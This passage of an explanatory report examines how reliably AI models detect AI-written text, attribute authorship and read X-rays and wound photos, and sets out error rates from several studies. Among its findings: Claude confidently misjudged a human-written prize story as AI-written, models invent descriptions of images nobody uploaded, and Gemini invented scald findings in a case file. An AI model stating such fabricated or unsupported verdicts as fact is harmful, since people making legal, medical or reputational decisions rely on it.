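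Most of the documents came from public datasets, which the models may have seen in training. Desai and colleagues therefore also tested 200 stories from after the training cutoffs, and accuracy fell by at most 3.4 percent. Opus 5.5's explanations sometimes cited a date from before the arrival of chatbots as evidence that a text was human. To test this reason, the researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026. At most four of the model's verdicts on prose or on ideas changed, no more than when they reran the same prompt. The dates apparently did not decide most verdicts, even when the model cited them.

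One of the paper's authors, Bradley Emi, works for Pangram Labs, which also gave the project free credits. Another works for Google DeepMind. Pangram has little to gain from a finding that general assistants match its product. But the paper tested Pangram's detector and also used it to supply the "human" labels on the newer articles, so that part of the evidence is weaker. The paper cites a September 2026 evaluation by another company, Vals AI, which found that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were competitive with commercial detectors.

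This comes close to what PCAST asked of a forensic method, at least for English prose of reasonable length (the documents averaged 751 words). It is less clear how far the figures apply when someone pastes a paragraph into a chat window and types "did AI write this?" The test prompt made each model list its observations before giving a verdict, and that order raised accuracy.

### What the false alarm rates would mean for a prize

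Suppose a short story prize receives 7,806 entries, all of them by people, and the organisers run every one past a model. The number of innocent writers they would accuse depends on the model and on which false alarm rate applies:

| Model and test material | False alarm rate | Writers wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, trusted human documents | 0.01 percent | about 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, same documents | 0.1 percent | about 8 |
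| Gemini 4 Carbon, newer news articles | 0.5 percent | about 39 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, trusted human documents | 2.15 percent | about 168 |

No row is certain to apply here, because the entries are new short stories, not old benchmark texts or news articles. If 5 percent of the entries (390) were AI-written, Carbon would catch about 379 of them. At a false alarm rate of 0.01 percent, nearly every flag would be correct, but at 0.5 percent, about one in eleven flagged entries would have been written by a person.

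Readers and journalists mostly check the winners. The chance of a false alarm on any one winner is small, but there are many prizes, and a check that finds nothing doesn't make the news. The public therefore hears about an unusually large share of the mistakes.

### The Granta case

The literary magazine Granta publishes the winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize on its website, though its editors don't help choose them. In May 2026 people speculated online that one winning story, Jamir Nazir's "The Serpent in the Grove", was at least partly AI-generated. Granta showed the story to Claude and asked whether it was AI-generated.

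Sigrid Rausing, Granta's publisher, described the reply in a public statement. The long reply concluded that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". It ended more cautiously, saying that a few passages, including a morning greeting and a paragraph about an acre of land, had odd details of a kind that models are still bad at inventing. If the story had a human core, it said, that core was in those passages, and AI had elaborated around them.

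That ending expressed doubt only about how much of the story AI had written. It left out the possibility that Nazir had written all of it, and the passages Rausing quoted gave no error rate for such judgments. Anyone who repeated only the words "almost certainly" would have lost even that limited doubt. Rausing was more careful than Claude, and said in the statement that the judges might have rewarded AI plagiarism but also that the AI's critique might be biased. Granta kept the stories online until the Commonwealth Foundation, which is responsible for the prize, reached a conclusion.

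Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) reported on 30 June that the Foundation was satisfied that Nazir had not used AI to write the story, which went on to win the overall prize. If that finding is correct, Claude raised a false alarm and stated it with near certainty.

Desai and colleagues open their paper with this case. Many people had mocked Granta for simply asking Claude, and they argue that the magazine was "not naive, but just a few months early". They add in a footnote that Nazir was cleared. Their argument reasonably describes how fast models improved, but the accuracy of models tested in the autumn is not evidence about a reply an earlier model gave in May. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model released five months before Granta's check, got both labels right only 59 percent of the time. Even a model with a very low false alarm rate will sometimes flag a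 human story, and the Foundation's finding concerns this particular story.

### Drafts and dated files

A similar dispute began in October 2026. Zimbabwean author Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza had won the $10,000 Caine Prize for African Writing with "The Blue Fighter", a story about family and economic collapse. The Atlantic then published an article suggesting that AI wrote the story. Mutsaka (2026) reports in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* that Pangram had classified all of it as AI-generated except an excerpt from another author's poem. Kundizeza denied this and said the story drew on events in his life.

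The prize opened a review on 11 October and closed it a month later. According to the Caine Prize's *Press* page, the reviewers interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that first published the story. An independent digital forensic investigator analysed his drafts' metadata, the information a file stores about its history. Four Word documents from before the final submission represented up to 27 hours of writing and editing. He began the work in April 2025 and finished it that June, after a long exchange with the poet whose work inspired the story. The review found no evidence of generative AI, and the award stands.

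Drafts and file histories are provenance evidence, as watermarks and signed metadata are for photos. A detector only compares the finished text with typical human and AI prose. Dated drafts show how this particular text was written, so an unusual style can't count against the writer. File dates can be changed, so drafts are stronger evidence when they agree with records that other people hold. The Caine reviewers had documents from both the author and the publisher, as well as the interviews.

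Missing drafts prove very little. Some writers save over the same file every day or throw away their notebooks, and few keep records in case someone accuses them later. Treating missing drafts as a sign of AI use would repeat the mistake of treating a missing watermark as a sign that a photo is real.

The Caine Prize concluded that detection tools alone are not a reliable basis for deciding authorship. Pangram raised no false alarms in 9,687 documents, but its true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.03 percent, which would produce false alarms among the many thousands of stories that magazines publish. Those documents also included peer reviews, student essays, news and other writing, and the rate for a particular kind of fiction could be higher than the average. From 2027 the prize will require AI declarations from the publishers who submit stories and from shortlisted writers, and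 it will publish a process for handling future concerns.

### Whether the accusations are biased

Mutsaka reports that some people asked on social media whether Black authors were being unfairly targeted. The question was still being discussed on 5 December, when Bartlett (2026) wrote in *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* that the case had raised concerns about racial bias and about who gets to define human writing.

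Such a bias could arise in two ways. First, a detector might wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others. The results on the collection Desai and colleagues used are slightly reassuring here, since it included 657 essays by people learning English, and Carbon wrongly flagged only one of all the trusted English documents. But learners' essays are not literary fiction, and none of the 24 datasets is a collection of African stories.

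African writers could also be wrongly accused more often simply because readers check more of their stories. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 0.5 percent of human-written stories, whoever wrote them. If suspicious readers check 2,000 stories by African writers and 200 by European writers, they will wrongly accuse about ten African writers and one European writer. A better detector would reduce both numbers, but the ratio would stay the same until readers changed whom they check.

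### Naming the author

Users also ask which person wrote something. Desai and colleagues gave models 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, whose text and authorship had never been public. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55 percent of them without a list of candidates. It also found the right username for 31 percent of Reddit comments. That figure was 69 percent for commenters with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year and 2 percent for those with none.

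These differences probably reflect how much of a person's writing the model saw in training. The researchers separately gave each model only a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. This rating predicted success well. Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92 percent of the stories by authors it rated as well known to it, but of fewer than 2 percent of texts by people it rated as unknown. On Reddit, the rating was a better predictor than the number of posts of which accounts the model could identify. These results don't establish whether self-rated familiarity signals competence on other tasks.

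A manager who asks a model which employee wrote an anonymous complaint will usually get a guess, because the model has no examples of the staff's writing. Supplying samples might help, but this test did not cover that task. Much of what looks like recognising a style may also come from linking a subject to the people who write about it. Given only the title and abstract of a new research paper and asked who works on that problem, Opus 5.5 named one of the paper's authors in 53 percent of cases, compared with 76 percent from the full text.

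Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with at least 80 percent confidence in only 0.3 percent of its answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 5.1 percent, and it reported the highest average confidence of the five models tested despite performing very poorly. Correct answers can also be dangerous in this task, since they can expose a whistleblower or a victim of abuse.

A model can be good at identifying which AI wrote some texts and bad at identifying others. Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8 percent of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for only 35 percent of texts from eight other developers. It attributed nearly all the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. When it had to name the exact model, it was right for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. A user who had seen it name the right company for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI texts would have had no reason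 to expect it to do so badly at naming the exact model.

### How examiners compare handwriting

A document examiner starts with questioned writing, whose author is in doubt, and known writing from one person. The examiner first checks that both samples are original, natural and long enough to compare. The examiner then compares features such as the spacing of letters, the way they connect, and how far the tail of a "g" drops below the line, according to Scientific American. This is difficult because nobody writes the same way twice. Mood, medication, the pen and the surface all change a person's writing, so the examiner has to decide whether a difference lies within one writer's normal range. There is no generally accepted formula for this process, and a second examiner should verify the conclusion.

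The main error rates come from the FBI-funded study with the five-point scale, *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* (2022). Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues gave 86 practising examiners up to 100 comparisons each, mostly of about half a page of writing. They chose different writers whose handwriting looked alike, and left out the easy pairs. Examiners wrongly gave a definite match in 3.1 percent of different-writer comparisons and wrongly gave a definite exclusion in 1.1 percent of same-writer comparisons.

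The full results also show how much each conclusion is worth. The last column gives its likelihood ratio:

| Examiner's conclusion | Same writer | Different writers | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely the same writer | 54.0 percent | 3.1 percent | 17 to 1 for the same writer |
| Probably the same writer | 34.3 percent | 4.8 percent | 7 to 1 for the same writer |
| No conclusion | 8.5 percent | 14.7 percent | 1.7 to 1 for different writers |
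| Probably different writers | 2.1 percent | 47.8 percent | 23 to 1 for different writers |
| Definitely different writers | 1.1 percent | 29.6 percent | 27 to 1 for different writers |

A definite match is useful evidence, but if the odds before the examination were even, it would still leave about a 5 percent chance that the writers were different. On average, a "definite" exclusion is little stronger as evidence than a "probable" one.

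False matches were not evenly distributed. Eight examiners made 61 of the 114. Pairs of twins produced false matches in 8.7 percent of comparisons, against 2.5 percent for other pairs. Counting repeat viewings, examiners wrongly matched one pair of twins 23 times, and rated the comparison easy or very easy in 19 of those cases. Most false matches in the whole study were on comparisons the examiner had found easy, so an examiner's confidence was little assurance that a match was correct.

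Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, argues that the 3.1 percent figure is too low because it leaves out wrong "probably" answers, which jurors seem to weigh as heavily as definite ones, and includes inconclusive answers in the total. Counting the former and excluding the latter, Kukucka arrives at 8.2 percent, or 9.1 percent for the examiners who finished every comparison. (The percentages in the original study give about 9.3 percent, not 8.2.) In *Reply to Kukucka*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) point out that they had reported several ways of handling inconclusive answers, and that examiners use "probably" to express a weaker conclusion. Both calculations are legitimate but measure different things, and someone who will treat "probably the same writer" as a match should use the higher figure.

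None of these rates applies to the signatures on a bank card and a will. The study contained no signatures, and its writers had not tried to disguise their handwriting or copy anyone else's. A signature also contains far less writing than half a page, and Hicklin and colleagues found that more known writing, or known writing with the same words, led to more correct conclusions. In a dispute over a will, a false exclusion may be the more damaging mistake, because it means calling a genuine signature a forgery.

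### What is known about assistants and handwriting

A general-purpose model has done only moderately well at this kind of comparison. In *Vision-Language Model Based Handwriting Verification*, Chauhan, Satbhai and colleagues (2024) showed GPT-4o 1,000 pairs of samples of the handwritten word "and". In half the pairs, the same person had written both samples. GPT-4o was right about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network that the researchers had trained on about 130,000 pairs, scored 84 percent. When trained on a tenth as many pairs, it scored 72 percent, only slightly better than GPT-4o, which had no training on the task.

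GPT-4o did no better on whole letters, scoring 65 percent, although a letter contains far more evidence than one word. Chauhan and colleagues caution that the results on letters varied a lot because the sample was small.

The researchers thought the main advantage of such models was that they could explain their verdicts. GPT-4o could describe the strokes that matched or differed and mark where they were, which the researchers hoped would win the trust of document examiners who are sceptical of unexplained scores. But these explanations could mislead an ordinary user, because a marked-up picture with a list of matching strokes looks like an examiner's report, and about three in ten of the verdicts that came with them were wrong.

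Nobody seems to have published a comparable score for the assistants of late 2026, so it is not known whether they compare handwriting well or poorly. GPT-4o was barely better than chance at recognising AI prose, but two years later the best models got 94 percent right, so GPT-4o's handwriting score is weak evidence of how well newer models would do. They may have improved just as much at comparing handwriting. But AI-written text is common on the web pages that models train on, while pairs of letters with a confirmed writer are probably much rarer, so the improvement may also have been very small.

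Being able to read handwriting doesn't enable a model to identify who wrote it. *Comparative evaluation of handwriting recognition by large language models* (Jacobs, Beca and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three GPT-based models could read the names and doses in a list of ten medicines that 33 people had copied out. To do that well, a model has to ignore the differences between one person's "g" and another's, but a handwriting examiner looks for those differences.

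## What does this scan or injury show?

Doctors can usually find out later whether a swollen wrist was broken, while a disputed signature may never get a definite answer. Doctors can repeat the X-ray, order a CT scan or operate, so researchers can collect X-rays with known answers and count an assistant's mistakes.

### Three assistants and six doctors

*Temporal Reproducibility of Fracture Interpretation in Forensic Radiography* (Aydogan, Köksal and colleagues, 2026) used 300 X-rays from a Turkish hospital's emergency department. All came from legal cases, mostly traffic accidents and assaults, and each showed one of six long bones in an adult's arm or leg. Half showed a fracture that emergency doctors, orthopaedic surgeons and radiologists had agreed on. In the other half, doctors had found no fracture at the time and none appeared in later records.

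In December 2025 the researchers uploaded every image to ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 through the public websites. Each assistant had to decide whether the bone was broken and, if so, describe the fracture. Three specialists in forensic medicine and three in emergency medicine did the same task, also without any information about the patient. Specificity in this table is the share of healthy bones that a reader correctly cleared, or 100 percent minus the false alarm rate:

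| Reader | Accuracy | Detection rate | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic specialists (median of three) | 84.3 percent | 76.7 percent | 92.0 percent |
| Emergency specialists (median of three) | 90.3 percent | 92.0 percent | 94.7 percent |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 83.0 percent | 70.0 percent | 96.0 percent |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.7 percent | 62.7 percent | 92.7 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3 percent | 81.3 percent | 11.3 percent |

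ChatGPT was more accurate than two of the six doctors, none of whom was a radiologist. But it missed 45 of the 150 fractures and Gemini missed 56, while no doctor missed more than 35. The best two doctors raised no false alarms and missed only four or five fractures, but one emergency specialist flagged 49 healthy bones as broken. All six would probably have done better at work, where a doctor knows how the patient was hurt and where the pain is.

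Claude reported a fracture in 122 of the 150 broken bones and in 133 of the 150 healthy ones. Its likelihood ratio was therefore about 0.9, so a bone was no more likely to be broken when Claude reported a fracture. Judged by detection rate alone, Claude would have ranked first among the three assistants.

Most broken wrists involve the radius, one of the two bones of the forearm. On X-rays of the radius, ChatGPT was right 76 percent of the time, Gemini 68 percent and Claude 50 percent. The median was 82 percent for the forensic specialists and 94 percent for the emergency specialists. These figures are rough, because there were only 50 images of each bone. They also don't apply to children, whose bones break differently. *Artificial intelligence meets pediatric orthopedics* tested older models on children's elbows. ChatGPT-4o recognised 7.1 percent of the least displaced fractures, and Gemini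 2.0 recognised 83.3 percent.

### The same X-rays a month later

In January 2026 Aydogan and colleagues gave the same assistants the same images and the same prompt again:

| Assistant | Accuracy, December | Accuracy, January | Agreement with itself (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 83.0 percent | 77.8 percent | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.7 percent | 73.6 percent | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3 percent | 54.9 percent | 0.13 |

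Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of answers agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters when an assistant strongly favors one answer. An assistant that randomly answered "fracture" 90 percent of the time would give the same answer twice on 82 percent of images, but its kappa would be zero. The values in the table are averages over the six bones. Claude's kappa was zero for the radius and two other bones.

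An assistant's accuracy can stay the same while its verdicts on individual X-rays change. Suppose it reads the same 100 X-rays in December and January and gets 80 right each time. It may have made the same 20 mistakes in both months, but if it got a completely different 20 wrong in January, 40 of its verdicts have changed.

It is unclear how many verdicts changed in this study, because the published figures are inconsistent. Aydogan and colleagues report 12 changed verdicts for ChatGPT, eight from right to wrong and four from wrong to right, a net loss of four correct answers. But a 5.2-point fall in accuracy over 300 images would require a net loss of about 16. They report 32 changed verdicts for Claude, but its accuracy rose while its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of "fracture" verdicts that are right, fell from 60.2 to 47.1 percent. If the January accuracy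 and F1 score both cover all 300 images, Claude reported about 105 fractures that month, down from 255 in December, so at least 150 verdicts must have changed.

Changes like these do less damage in triage, where a hospital decides which patients need attention first. If an assistant sorts the queue and a doctor still reads every X-ray, the hospital can plan around a known error rate, and a patient whose arm keeps hurting will probably come back. In court, the reading of one X-ray can affect who is responsible for an injury and who gets compensation. If the claimant's lawyer uploads it in December and gets "fracture", and the other side uploads it in January and gets "no fracture", one answer is wrong, and the assistant's average accuracy doesn't help the judge decide which. PCAST also listed repeatability as a condition for a valid forensic method.

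Doctors may also give different answers when they judge the same case twice. The paper describes this as rare among human experts, but the researchers did not retest the six doctors. On the radius, the doctors in each specialty agreed with one another only moderately (kappa 0.54 and 0.52). Consistency also doesn't make an answer right, since an assistant that answered "fracture" every time would be consistent but wrong whenever there was no fracture.

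The cause of the changes is also uncertain. Assistants' answers are partly random, but companies can update a model without changing its name, and ChatGPT-5.2 had been public for only three days at the first test. A lawyer or patient using the public website could not tell whether a change came from randomness or an update.

### Results for newer models

Newer models have replaced all three, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the fracture test with the newer ones. The closest evidence comes from Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), a set of 50 difficult cases from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 30 percent, the highest of the models tested, and radiologists scored 83 percent. Two months later, CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reported scores on the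 same cases of 51 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 45 percent for radiology trainees.

RadLE 2.0, which followed in July 2026, has 200 cases. The lab tested 16 models on them, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the models, close to that of the radiologists. The main score also deducts points for confident mistakes. On that score, the radiologists got 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, got 758.

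Gemini 3 Pro missed 56 of 150 fractures in the Turkish study. This is compatible with its RadLE result because the two tests measure different things. RadLE tests diagnosis in difficult cases, while the Turkish study tested whether the model could tell if an X-ray showed anything wrong, and half of the X-rays did not.

The newest models may give more repeatable answers, though the evidence isn't specifically medical. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models 161 questions about scientific images, three times each. In early November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 103 questions answered correctly all three times, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 101. Many models answered a similar number correctly at least once, but the leaders did so far more consistently. Even Gemini 4 Carbon got more than a third of the questions wrong at least once.

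### Gunshot wounds

Entrance and exit wounds show which way a bullet travelled. Sessa, Guardo and colleagues (2025), in *From Description to Diagnostics*, showed 28 photographs of entrance wounds and eight of exit wounds to a February 2024 version of ChatGPT-4. They asked it to describe each one from a medico-legal point of view, corrected its mistakes, and then showed it the same photographs again. On the second attempt, its answers were right for 68 percent of the entrance wounds and three of the eight exit wounds (38 percent).

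These results are poor, given that the researchers had just supplied the correct labels for the same photographs. The abstract reports a significant improvement on entrance wounds, but the difference from the first attempt was not significant in the paper's own tests. ChatGPT was much better at recognising whether there was a wound than at telling which kind it was. It got 88 percent of 40 photographs of uninjured skin right at first, and 95 percent after feedback.

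The test also withheld information that a forensic pathologist would have. The researchers cropped each photograph to the wound and did not mention the weapon, the distance or the part of the body. For another 40 photographs, from real deaths, the pathologists based their labels on autopsies and ballistic tests as well as the wound's appearance. The study is therefore a fair test of what ChatGPT-4 could do with a photograph alone, but it provides little evidence about current models.

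### Judging a written record

Two studies from 2026 tested models on documents instead of images. In *Can large language models serve as consultants for forensic cause of death*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) removed the analysis and conclusion from 118 real case files from a Chinese government library. In June 2025, they had GPT-4o, OpenAI o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 write their own. Two senior pathologists scored the results from 1 to 5, and most scores were 3 or higher. The four models' conclusions did not differ significantly in accuracy. A smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, which an institute can run on its own computers, identified the main cause of death in 28 of 30 cases. But the case library is public, so the models may have been trained on some of the answers.

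Correct conclusions often came with false details. The pathologists found factual errors in 21 to 27 of each model's reports. In one case, Gemini described grazes on a dead person's legs and elbow as scalds from hot water, although the tissue examination had ruled out burns.

For *Could ChatGPT and co. replace forensic experts?* (2026), Bérar, Allain and Bouvet wrote nine fictional cases of one to two pages. In February 2025, they put each case five times to ChatGPT-4 Turbo, Gemini and Mistral AI, asking whether the medical care met accepted standards. Of the 135 answers, 86 matched the conclusion of a three-expert panel. A model gave conflicting answers in five of the 27 sets of repeated answers. Gemini was consistent but wrong about a patient who had received amoxicillin despite a known allergy to it, finding no fault all five times.

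When a model works from a written record, a pathologist has already examined the body and described the findings, so the model only has to reason from them. If it invents a scald, a reader can catch the error by checking the file. With an X-ray, the model has to find any fracture itself, and a reader can't tell from its answer whether it missed one. Some models even describe scans that nobody uploaded. But a conclusion based on a written record will lack anything the pathologist missed or left out.

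A record can also reveal the outcome. In one of the fictional cases, an emergency department sent home a patient who turned out to have a brain infection. Mistral found fault with the care all five times. When the researchers ended the case at the patient's discharge, it found no fault in any of five attempts. The later diagnosis apparently made the decision to discharge the patient look worse, although the doctors could not have known it at the time.

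An AI model can get much of its score on a radiology exam from the text of the questions alone. In *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, Gemini 3 Pro answered 85.3 percent of the image-based questions correctly with the images and 74.3 percent without them. GPT-5.1 did no better with the images than without them. A user who uploads a wrist X-ray and types "is it broken?" gives the model almost no text to work from.

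### A tool tested for one task

AI has performed very well in some kinds of medical imaging. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomised trials. The best known is a Swedish trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, in which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly divided about 106,000 women into two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other, software called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9 and two read those with a 10, with suspicious spots marked by the software.

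The detection rate was 80.5 percent in the group with AI support, compared with 73.8 percent in the group without it, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both. Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The detection rate with AI measures the combined performance of the radiologists and the software, because a radiologist read every mammogram.

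Transpara is an image-recognition network built for mammograms, and its results depend on the version. The trial used version 1.7. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, that version gave the top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5 percent. An update can therefore change which women's mammograms a second radiologist reads, even if the rules stay the same. Results also need checking in new places. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers tested a system at five screening services, and its performance held up despite differences in patients and practices.

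The Swedish trial is not evidence that a chatbot will read a woman's uploaded mammogram correctly, though it might. The chatbot is a different tool from the one in the trial, and no radiologist reads the image alongside it. The woman may also have found a lump, which makes her chance of cancer much higher than that of the average woman at a routine screening.

An error rate that is good for fractures would also be too high for breast screening. The trial's figures imply that about eight in 1,000 women had cancer. With a specificity of 98.5 percent, about 15 of the other 992 would get a false alarm. ChatGPT-5.2's specificity on fractures, 96 percent, was higher than most doctors' in the Turkish study, but in breast screening it would produce about 40 false alarms among the same 992 women.

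### Whether to answer anyway

*When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) cites research showing that patients see nearly half of radiology reports before the doctor who ordered the scan does. An assistant can fairly safely explain the terms in such a report, because a radiologist has already interpreted the image.

A chatbot may also help before an appointment. In a Lancet study described in Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, 98 patients of a Boston clinic talked to a chatbot up to five days before seeing their doctor. Its suggestions included the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. But the patients described their symptoms in conversation, and doctors monitored the conversations live.

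For an X-ray that nobody else will read soon, the value of an answer depends on the model and on what the user would otherwise do. Suppose that one in four people who upload an X-ray of a sore arm has a fracture, and that ChatGPT-5.2 performs as it did in December 2025. A "fracture" answer raises the chance of a break from 25 to 85 percent, which is a good reason to travel to a distant hospital. A "no fracture" answer lowers it to about 9 percent, which is useful to know, but if everyone who gets that answer stays at home, about one in eleven of them will have a broken bone. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 87 percent of users would be told that their arm was broken, and the answer would give them no information about whether it was.

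A doctor who wants a second look is in a better position because they can examine the patient and overrule the assistant. ChatGPT-5.2 raised few false alarms, so checking its suggestions would take little time. But it would help only if it caught fractures the doctor had missed, and Aydogan and colleagues don't report how often that happened. If both tend to miss the same faint fractures, a second look would make the doctor more confident without providing much new information.

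False reassurance about a mammogram is more dangerous than false reassurance about a broken arm. A broken arm usually keeps hurting, so the patient has a reason to seek help despite the wrong answer. Early breast cancer often causes no pain, and a woman reassured by a chatbot may not see a doctor until the cancer is harder to treat. The answer may also come without a warning, because assistants now add medical disclaimers less often than they once did.

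## How a model can tell that a question is beyond it

An assistant that gives an unsupported verdict on an X-ray may never have received the X-ray. It may have received a copy too small to show a thin fracture. It may have a good copy but read fractures badly, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the Turkish study. Or nobody may have tested how well it reads them. The user could get the same confident paragraph in all four cases, but each problem needs a different check:

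| Why the verdict is unsupported | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is missing or is the wrong item | The upload failed, or the user attached last year's scan | Comparing the files received with what the question is about |
| The item is too poor | A screenshot of a compressed photo, or only one known signature | Comparing the item with what the task requires |
| The model is weak at this kind of task | Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported fractures in broken and healthy bones alike | Testing the model on many items with known answers |
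| Nobody has measured whether the model is weak | Handwriting comparison by the assistants of late 2026 | Searching for such a test and finding none |

An assistant can check during the conversation whether an item it needs is missing or too poor to use. How good the item must be depends on the question. A compressed photo may be good enough to recognise a building but not to find traces of editing. A single genuine signature doesn't show how much the writer's signature varies, even if the scan is sharp.

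A model can't learn how often it misreads X-rays by examining a single one, so somebody has to test it beforehand. If the model reads fractures badly, a sharper copy of the image won't help. A model that nobody has tested may be excellent at reading them, so saying "I am bad at this" can be as unsupported as giving a verdict on the X-ray.

### Answers about images that nobody sent

A missing image should be the easiest of these problems to detect, since a simple program could count the attached files. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) found that leading models often failed to detect it. The researchers wrote 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, and sent them with no image and no warning. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants confidently described visual details more than 60 percent of the time on average. When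 the researchers added instructions common in AI tests, most models did so 90 to 100 percent of the time.

The researchers call such an answer a mirage. They distinguish it from a hallucination because the model invents the whole image rather than adding a false detail to a real image or text. The answer can still be correct, and nothing in its wording shows that there was no image. Later work also uses the term when a model is given a blank or wrong image and answers as if it had seen the right one. The two models that misdescribed the rally picture in Full Fact's trial may have produced mirages.

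To study medical mirages, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to make diagnoses from five kinds of image without supplying the images, 200 times for each kind. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. Heart attacks and melanoma came up often, so someone whose photo of a mole failed to upload could be told that the mole looks like cancer.

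Test scores don't expose the problem, because the wording of a question often gives away the answer. On six widely used benchmarks, four leading models kept an average of 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy without the images. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the X-rays removed. On questions held back from training, it beat the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10 percent on average.

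### Why ordinary training permits mirages

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way models learn to answer questions about images. In training, a model receives an image V and a question Q, and adjusts itself to make the correct answer A more probable. The training loss measures how improbable the model had rated the correct answers. With the image, the lowest average loss it can reach is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains when the image and the question are both known. A model that ignores the image can get down to H(A | Q). The difference is what ignoring the image costs:

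cost of ignoring the image = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

The last term, the conditional mutual information, is how much the image adds to what the question already reveals about the answer.

Suppose every training question asks whether an X-ray shows a fracture, and the X-ray always makes the answer clear. If half the answers are "yes", ignoring the X-rays raises the lowest achievable average loss by one bit per question, the largest increase possible for yes-or-no questions. If 99 percent are "yes", the increase is only 0.08 bits. A model could then come close to the best possible score without using any X-rays, by always giving "yes" a probability of 99 percent.

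Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so training never penalises a model for answering without the right image. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model then answers as if it had seen the most likely image for the question. People tend to collect images that show something noteworthy, so that image would often show disease, which fits the tendency toward disease that Asadi and colleagues found.

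The mathematics shows that ordinary training permits mirages, but not that it produces them. It assumes that models fill in what is missing. Across ten domains, from chest X-rays to scanned documents, having the image raised accuracy by between 1 and 77 percentage points, so a model may depend heavily on the image for one kind of question and hardly at all for another. Developers can add blank and wrong images to the training data, with declining to answer as the correct response.

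### Refusals that were well founded

Some models decline to answer when an image is missing. In *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models 2,579 questions with images from Japan's licensing exams for doctors, nurses and nine other health professions, both with and without the images. GPT-5 answered 79.7 percent correctly with the images and 56.8 percent without them. It declined to answer 11.2 percent of the questions without images, explaining that it had not received the figure.

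To check whether GPT-5 had been needlessly cautious, the researchers told it to give its best guess on the questions it had declined. It got 25 percent of 250 questions right, compared with about 20 percent expected by chance. GPT-5 mini did about as badly on its own declined questions. On the questions GPT-5 chose to answer without the images, its accuracy was about 64 percent. GPT-5's refusals were therefore well founded, because the text of the declined questions gave it almost no help in answering them.

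GPT-5 still declined much too rarely. Without the image, it answered about 32 percent of the questions wrongly, nearly three times the share it declined. Most of the other models almost never declined. Exam questions also contain far more clues to their answers than a bare "is this photo real?", for which any verdict without the photo is a guess.

### Noticing a problem only when told to look

*Beyond Blind Compliance* (Zhou, Wu and Chang, September 2026) is a benchmark that covers a wider range of flawed requests. It has 1,800 tasks about images that contain text, such as receipts, packaging, forms and charts, and 1,600 of them include a deliberate flaw. In some, the text needed for the answer is blurred or covered. Others ask about something not in the picture, misquote a total, refer to "the date" when the page has several, or leave out a necessary fact such as the currency. The remaining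 200 tasks are valid.

The researchers measured how often each model noticed the flaw, first without any instruction to check and then with an instruction to verify that the task could be completed. Both rates are shares of all 1,600 flawed tasks. A model didn't have to refuse, because pointing out or correcting the false premise before continuing also counted. The researchers separately measured how often each model wrongly rejected a valid task:

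| Model | Flaws noticed, unprompted | Flaws noticed, told to check | Valid tasks rejected, unprompted | Valid tasks rejected, told to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15.4 percent | 84.4 percent | 0 percent | 9.5 percent |
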